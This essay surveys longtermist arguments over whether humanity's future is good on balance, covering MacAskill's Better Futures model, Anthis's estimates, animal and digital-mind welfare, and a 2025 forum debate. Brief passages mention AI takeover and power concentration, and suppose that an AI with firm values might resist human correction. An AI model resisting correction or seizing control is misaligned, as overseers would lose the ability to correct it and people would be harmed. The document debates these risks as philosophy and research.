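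These ratios are well above one to one but finite, so most participants seem to have thought that happiness can outweigh ordinary suffering. Extreme suffering may be different. In Tomasik's survey of 99 people, about 45% would not accept a single minute of it for any amount of happiness. The sample was small, and the question was about trades within one life, which people usually find easier to accept than trades between lives.

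### Farmed and wild animals

MacAskill's view of animals' lives is bleaker. He thinks most farmed animals have bad lives, and he found few experts who disagree. One is the economist Bailey Norwood, who thinks most chickens raised for meat have good lives, though Norwood's co-author, Jayson Lusk, disagrees. Official records show that American slaughterhouses scalded 440,000 chickens alive in 2019. Because Americans eat about a seventh of the world's meat and American welfare standards are above average, MacAskill infers that millions of chickens probably die this way worldwide each year.

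MacAskill compares animals with humans by counting neurons, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz did, and he includes only vertebrates. He acknowledges in the notes to What We Owe The Future that if invertebrates were included, we would focus entirely on nematodes, a group of tiny worms, if we went by a simple neuron count.

It is much less clear whether wild animals have good lives, and on MacAskill's moral view even mildly happy ones may make the world worse. Because he is unsure which theory of population ethics is correct, he adopts a compromise between several. On this compromise, a life with wellbeing w contributes w − c, where c is a low positive threshold, so it improves the world only if w is above c. If c is 1, a million fish with a wellbeing of 0.1 each contribute −900,000, whereas on the total view they would contribute +100,000.

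MacAskill accepts that, on this view, the existence of most wild animals is probably bad. Spreading similar animals to other planets would then be bad too, even if they enjoyed their lives slightly more than they suffered. Vinding thinks the compromise is still too favorable to new lives, because the calculation behind it seems to leave out theories that give suffering extra weight.

### The argument from intentions

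MacAskill's optimism therefore depends less on how things stand now than on what people will do as they gain more power. People often pursue good things for their own sake. They eat ice cream because they enjoy it, and they help their children because they love them. They seldom pursue bad things for their own sake. Patients accept a painful operation to get well, and companies pollute rivers because it is cheaper than cleaning up. If people mostly want good things, greater wealth and better technology should help them get more of what they want.

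He applies this reasoning to the best and worst possible futures, which he calls eutopia and anti-eutopia. Many people might work towards eutopia because they wanted it, but hardly anyone would want anti-eutopia. He also thinks anti-eutopia would be worse than eutopia would be good. One reason is that natural selection may have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, since an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in an instant but can rarely gain as much at once.

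If anti-eutopia is k times as bad as eutopia is good, eutopia must be more than k times as likely for their combined expected value to be positive. MacAskill judges that the greater likelihood of eutopia outweighs the greater badness of anti-eutopia, and concludes that "we have grounds for hope". Plant calls this conclusion speculative.

### The futures between the extremes

Most of the probability probably lies between eutopia and anti-eutopia, and some critics think this changes the answer. The following numbers are only illustrative.

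| Future | Probability | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eutopia | 1% | +100 | +1 |
| Anti-eutopia | 0.05% | −1,000 | −0.5 |
| Everything between | 98.95% | −1 on average | −0.99 |
| Expected value | | | −0.49 |

Together, the two extremes have positive expected value, since eutopia is 20 times as likely as anti-eutopia, and anti-eutopia is only ten times as bad as eutopia is good. But the slightly bad futures between them make the total negative. If the average value of those futures were +1, the total would be about +1.49.

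The critics expect futures between the two extremes to be bad because suffering can occur without anyone intending it. Evolution produces suffering, and people who settled space would probably take along much of what sustains it, including water, DNA and computing power. MacAskill uses the two extremes only to make some progress on a hard question, and his later work pays much more attention to the futures between them.

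Good intentions also don't limit side effects. Anthis identifies farmed and wild animals as the largest sources of suffering today and asks what this implies about human motives. If nobody intends their suffering, that supports MacAskill's claim that people rarely seek harm, but it also suggests that intentions matter less than he hopes. Intentions may be becoming less important, because factory farming and people's ability to help wild animals are both recent. One could equally say that people do intend the suffering, since they could act to end it and choose not to.

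Better technology might end factory farming by producing meat without animals. It would do less to prevent harms in which suffering is part of the purpose. Anthis mentions war games, revenge, threats and sadism, any of which could involve digital minds. Self-interest will protect these minds only if they can leave a bad situation. If others own most of the beings who can suffer, the owners may get what they want while those beings do very badly.

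### Malevolent rulers and altered minds

Some people want others to suffer, and a few of them have ruled countries. MacAskill discusses such rulers, drawing on a biography of Mao and an essay by David Althaus and Tobias Baumann on the long-term risks from malevolent people. Sadists are rare in the general population, but their rarity is a poor guide to how much influence they will have, because rulers are not a random sample of that population. Narcissists seem drawn to power, and holding absolute power for a long time may change a person for the worse. If an autocrat could live on as a computer program, one cruel ruler might govern countless generations.

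Agnostics about the future raise a different difficulty, that our descendants may not have motives like ours. Suppose people alter their own minds to be less anxious, and this also makes them slightly more impulsive. They then decide what to alter next, and may choose something their parents would have thought reckless. Nobody today could predict what people would want after thousands of years of such changes. Governments might also engineer their citizens to conform, which could make them more hostile to outsiders. A world government might be able to forbid all this, but it would need so much control that a bad ruler could do enormous damage.

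Part of MacAskill's argument survives this objection, because even very unfamiliar minds would presumably seek what was good for themselves. Their concern for others is much less certain, and animals and powerless digital minds would depend on it.

### Anthis's overall estimate

Anthis thinks longtermists have considered too few of the relevant arguments. He guesses that more than 90% of the longtermists in effective altruism he raised the question with had never thought about it before. His essay lists six arguments that human expansion into space would have positive expected value, six that it would have negative expected value, and eleven that could point either way. Many come in opposing pairs. For example, agents often gain by cooperating, but they can also gain by threatening to create suffering.

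Anthis scored the strength of each argument, then combined his own and other people's scores using several methods. About 30% of the totals were highly negative, 40% weakly negative and 30% weakly positive. Almost none were highly positive. These percentages show how the result varies with the method and the scorer, not how likely the future is to be good or bad. He warns that the arguments overlap, which makes it easy to count the same evidence twice, and says readers should take all such estimates "with golf balls of salt".

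He concludes that the expected value of human expansion is "not highly positive". He thinks it would have to be highly positive to make preventing extinction a priority, because that work competes with other promising ways to help. He would also sometimes treat a small and speculative expected value as zero. Many longtermists will object to this because so many lives are at stake.

Anthis would move some effort from preventing extinction to improving the quality of the future, for instance by widening people's moral concern to include animals and digital minds. Within AI safety, he wants more work on which values a system should follow, since a system that served human interests might give other beings no more weight than people do now.

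## From whether the future is good to how good it could be, 2025 and 2026

Anthis wanted longtermists to put more effort into the quality of the future. MacAskill (2025) makes a similar case in *Better Futures*, but from a more optimistic starting point. He wrote this series of essays, two of them with Fin Moorhouse, at Forethought, which researches how the world should handle the arrival of advanced AI. The essays assume that the future is good on average and discuss how close it will come to the best that people could achieve.

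### Surviving and Flourishing

MacAskill treats the expected value of the future as the product of two factors. Surviving (S) is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe this century that would leave the future almost worthless. Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if we survive, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. MacAskill suggests rough figures of 80% for S and 10% for F.

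| Change | S × F | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.08 | |
| Survival becomes certain | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Flourishing becomes complete | 0.8 × 1 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

On these figures, falling short of the best feasible future is a problem 36 times as large as the risk of not surviving. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating that risk. Flourishing has more room for improvement than survival whenever S is higher than F. The argument therefore fails for anyone who thinks that humanity will probably die out but would do very well if it survived.

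### What the model assumes about extinction

MacAskill's *Supplement* (2026) sets out the model's assumptions. The extinction of all life that began on Earth is worth zero by definition, and the best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, is worth one. Any outcome within 0.1 percentage points of zero, such as a permanent takeover by AI systems that produce nothing of value, also counts as a failure to survive.

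A future much worse than extinction is not close to zero, so in this model it counts as survival and lowers Flourishing. Suppose the worst futures are ten times as bad as the best feasible one is good. If they make up 1% of the futures in which we survive, and the others are worth 0.1 on average, Flourishing is

0.99 × 0.1 − 0.01 × 10 = −0.001.

A 1% chance of the worst futures would cancel all the expected good in the rest.

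MacAskill assumes that Flourishing is positive, so his model cannot settle the sign of the future. If Flourishing were −0.05, making survival certain would lower the expected value from −0.04 to −0.05, while raising Flourishing would still increase it.

Setting the value of extinction at zero also leaves out whoever might replace us. MacAskill thinks that if only humans died out, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if no life from Earth did. If aliens would otherwise use half the resources our descendants could have used, some of what our descendants achieve only replaces what aliens would have done. Under his simplifying assumptions, including that aliens would use resources as well as we would, a Flourishing of 10% then falls to about 7.7%.

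A world that needs saving may be worse than average. In one of MacAskill's examples, the world is equally likely to be well run, with a Flourishing of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with a Flourishing of 1% and a 38% risk. Average Flourishing is 10%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, and expected Flourishing is only 1.9%. Preventing the catastrophe is worth about a fifth of what it would be if expected Flourishing were 10%.

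The correlation could also run the other way. If much more efficient algorithms are possible, AI might advance dangerously fast, but each unit of computing power could eventually support more value. Preventing an AI takeover would then tend to save unusually valuable worlds. MacAskill finds this argument weaker but accepts that the matter is debatable.

### Why the best futures may be a narrow target

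The low figure for Flourishing depends on very good futures being hard to reach, even for a rich and peaceful civilisation. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue for this in *No Easy Eutopia*. They use "eutopia" for a future at least 90% as good as the best feasible one, and "mostly great" for one at least half as good.

Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or other grave wrongs. At the time, these wrongs were often far from obvious, even to the victims. Moorhouse and MacAskill think future people could be free, wealthy and content while making mistakes just as serious. Being content, they would have little reason to look for such mistakes. They might misunderstand what makes a life go well, ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, or stay in one solar system when they could have filled galaxies with happy people.

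One mistake could matter a great deal if the value of a future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. A future that scores 0.9 on each of ten factors is then worth 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.35, and one that scores close to zero on any factor is worth almost nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider five independent factors that each vary randomly between 0 and 1. The average future is then worth about 0.03, which is about 6.5% of 0.48, the value that only one future in a thousand exceeds.

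Whether the factors multiply is a moral judgment. If they add up instead, the future that scores 0.9 on all ten is still 90% as good as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill defend multiplying by pointing out that severe depression can ruin a life that is going well in every other respect. This makes it plausible that some flaws are devastating on their own, but their argument depends on there being many such flaws that are easy to miss.

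### Which moral views make the target narrow

On the total view, value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. To achieve most of that value, people would have to use most of those galaxies and put their resources to the best uses, which probably produce far more value than almost any others.

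The essays measure value by gambles. A future is worth 0.1 if it is as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. On the total view, even a minute chance of filling the galaxies can therefore be better than a guaranteed wonderful society around our own sun. In March 2025, Tremlett (2025) hosted the online discussion *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, where MacAskill called this implication the most serious problem for classical utilitarianism. He added that the alternatives also have serious problems and that he had no positive view he was excited about.

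One alternative is to put an upper limit on how good a future can be. If good and bad things count separately, each up to its own limit, mostly great futures may still be a narrow target. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a civilisation spread across 10<sup>22</sup> stars that devotes one star system's worth of resources to bad things. If one happy solar system gets a future halfway to the limit on good things, one bad system is enough to stop the whole future from being mostly great. Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit makes the target much wider, but then a tiny shift in the balance could turn a future no better than extinction into a eutopia.

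These differences can reverse the ranking of two options. Suppose a safer option has a 5% chance of the best feasible future, a 90% chance of a happy society in our solar system and a 5% chance of extinction. A riskier option has a 70% chance of the best feasible future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst feasible future. The essay's illustrative values give the two options the following expected values.

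| Moral view | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on good or bad | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Limits on both | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| A limit on good only | 0.77 | about −999 |

Someone unsure which view is right must decide how to compare these scales. Moorhouse and MacAskill try several methods and find that some favor the safer option and others the riskier one.

### Whether people will agree on what is good

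People might still hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but engineers build aeroplanes. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, considers whether most people with power would come to the right moral view and act on it.

People agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any goal. Once technology has supplied them, people who value only pleasure and people who value satisfied desires may want very different lives. Two people who set out from the same place are still close after ten metres but could be far apart after a hundred miles, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think present agreement may similarly look strong partly because people have done so little moral reflection.

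Superintelligent advisers could correct errors of fact and reasoning. But people might choose advisers who share their assumptions, as politicians do, or ignore advice that conflicts with what they want. If there is an objective moral truth, it may seem so strange that people don't want to follow it. If there isn't, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with exactly the same ones.

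Greater wealth might make people more generous, since most people want only so much for themselves. Current evidence for this is weak. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, which Forethought estimates is around 6% of what their fortunes could earn. Past moral progress also depended heavily on oppressed people speaking up for themselves, but chickens cannot do that, and companies could design digital minds never to complain.

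### How trade between values could help

A minority with good values might still achieve most of what it wants by trading. Suppose most people want a pleasant society in the Milky Way, while a few want to fill the universe with happy beings. If the majority keeps the Milky Way and the minority takes the other galaxies, both get nearly everything they want. People who care about digital minds could likewise pay others to treat those minds better, if better treatment costs little.

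Trade works less well when both sides want as many resources as possible for incompatible purposes. Trade also creates opportunities for threats. For example, someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless someone who does hands over resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that if carrying out such threats takes up even a small but meaningful share of future resources, the future will probably be worse than extinction on moral views that count good and bad separately and put a limit only on the good. They therefore recommend preventing such threats even if doing so requires large sacrifices.

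In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put Flourishing, the expected value of the future if we survive, below 1% of what it might be. The arguments about agreement and trade raised his estimate to around 10%, and closer analysis lowered it to between 5% and 10%. These are personal judgments, and a roughly tenfold change within three years suggests they could change greatly again.

### Control of AI, its values and digital minds

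If powerful people will not reliably come to share good values, who controls advanced AI matters a great deal. Under a single ruler, few moral views would have any resources to trade with. Stefan Torges of Forethought argues in *Paths to extreme power concentration* (November 2026) that unconstrained control of sufficiently powerful AI could let one person or a small group take over. 80,000 Hours now ranks extreme power concentration as its second most important problem, and Forethought reports that its research was one of the main influences on the ranking.

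MacAskill also wants AI systems to have good, reflective values of their own and to be corrigible, which means that they let people correct them. A system that is only corrigible will serve cruel owners as readily as kind ones. But the two aims can conflict, because a system with firm values of its own might resist correction when those values are mistaken. MacAskill and Tom Davidson returned to the subject in *The importance of AI character* (March 2026). MacAskill thinks people can already shape an AI system's character but are neglecting it.

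He expects digital minds to matter far more than wild animals in the long run. The sun produces about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so our solar system alone could support over a billion times as many digital beings as wild animals. If people own these beings as they now own software, the owners might treat them terribly. But if digital minds get full voting rights and multiply quickly, they could soon outvote humans, and anyone who thinks human values are especially important might see that as a disaster.

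A decision about digital minds would matter most if later generations could not reverse it. MacAskill sees two main ways that values or institutions could become permanent. AI systems could enforce the same rules indefinitely and might even keep rulers alive. Alternatively, other star systems could be so easy to defend that nobody could ever dislodge their first settlers. To keep options open, he suggests making early commitments explicitly temporary and slowing AI's rapid self-improvement.

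In *Viatopia*, a separate essay from January 2026, MacAskill describes the condition he hopes to reach, a state from which society can guide itself towards a nearly best future, whatever that turns out to be. He thinks viatopia would probably have very little existential risk, many competing moral views and careful ways of making major decisions. Aiming for viatopia avoids committing to one vision of utopia, but like the argument from option value, it depends on later people choosing well. As Torges put it in another article of November 2026, "AI can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming," so those people may also need a long time.

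### Whether anyone can improve the future in this way

MacAskill thinks his case is most likely to fail on tractability, or how much progress extra work would bring. A single company can fund research on controlling AI, and a single country can stockpile masks for a pandemic. But rights for digital minds and rules for settling space usually need laws, often international ones, and some people will oppose them out of self-interest. Future AI systems may also do much of the research better, and work that starts now may take too long to matter.

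He replies that preventing AI takeover looked hopeless a decade ago, but years of research and new organisations have since made it practical. He also expects work on Flourishing to remain neglected, because most people want to avoid dying but few worry about subtle moral errors thousands of years from now. Using the US government's value of about $10 million per statistical life, he calculates that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of everyone in the country dying. In the discussion Tremlett hosted, Tremlett and another participant doubted that a figure designed for small risks is much use for assessing catastrophes.

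MacAskill guesses that Flourishing is about 100 times as large a problem as Surviving, and 10 to 100 times as neglected. Multiplying these figures makes work on Flourishing at least 1,000 times as valuable, if both problems are equally tractable. But he claims only that the two are of comparable priority, which suggests he has serious doubts about tractability or his own figures.

In the same discussion, Mogensen raised the related worry that extinction is permanent, while later events could undo improvements in values or institutions unless something locks them in. MacAskill answered that lock-in this century is considerably more likely than extinction. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely, though he had not thought about it much. Tyler John, a researcher and grantmaker, described trajectory changes as roughly long-term power grabs by people with particular values.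 Viatopia partly avoids this objection by leaving the final choice open, though valuing open debate and careful reflection is itself a moral position.

### Preventing the worst futures first

Work to prevent s-risks also raises Flourishing, and MacAskill says it might be the top priority under some values. He thinks bad things such as suffering deserve perhaps four to ten times as much weight as good things. He still suspects that pursuing the best futures is generally more important, because he expects missed opportunities to be more common than the creation of bad things. He notes that many people who work on s-risks have concluded that they are "clueless" about how to reduce them.

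Preventing the worst futures could easily be more valuable instead. If such a future is worth −10, moving one percentage point of probability from it to a future worth zero adds 0.1 to Flourishing. Moving one point from a typical future worth 0.1 to the best feasible one adds only 0.009, about 11 times less. But if the worst futures have a total probability of 0.1%, replacing them all with futures worth zero would add only 0.01. The comparison therefore depends on how likely the worst futures are and on whether anyone can prevent them.

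On views that give happiness no weight, the best feasible future is one without suffering, which is no better than an empty universe. Several contributors to Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025) argued from similar positions. One thought that extinction is not bad in itself, but that a future full of suffering would be very bad. Another argued that altruists should concentrate on suffering because it gets less attention than humanity's survival, which most people already want. A third thought that preventing extinction could well do harm, but doubted that anyone knows how to improve the distant future.

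### The 2025 debate on existential choices

These exchanges were part of a week-long debate on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2025, five months before *Better Futures* came out. In *Announcing*, Tremlett (2025) asked whether an extra person or donor would do more good by reducing the chance of our extinction or by increasing the value of futures in which we survive. Forum users rated on a scale how strongly they agreed or disagreed that preventing extinction should come first. The wrap-up post, *Best of*, shows the final vote only as an image.

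"Our" extinction meant the end of all intelligent life that began on Earth, so a future in which AI systems killed every human and then lived good lives would not count as extinction. Preventing futures worse than extinction counted as improving the future. Some voters ignored these definitions because they differed so much from the ordinary meaning of extinction, which makes the votes hard to compare.

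Estimates of the risk also varied widely with the definition. Moorhouse put the chance of extinction in this sense at much less than 1% this century, since AI systems would probably outlive any catastrophe they caused. MacAskill put the chance of passing a point of no return at between 1% and 5%. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, doubted that AI successors would matter morally and estimated a risk of about 90% without a global moratorium. If survival is 10% likely and Flourishing is also 10%, the two problems in MacAskill's model are the same size.

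Many who favored preventing extinction agreed that improving the future might matter more but did not see how to do it. Those who favored improving the future often replied that survival is worth little, or does harm, unless people first learn to treat animals and digital minds better. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who voted strongly for improving the future, partly rejected the choice because much of the available work serves both aims. Another Forum user, jackva, objected that few projects clearly serve only one aim, and that debating whether to trade away protection against extinction could alienate potential allies.

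In 2026, Forum users discussed a narrower question, whether AI that goes well for humans would also go well for other sentient beings. A commenter on *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic* noted that if a good outcome for humans guaranteed a good one for other sentient beings, the case for relying on conventional AI safety work would be stronger.
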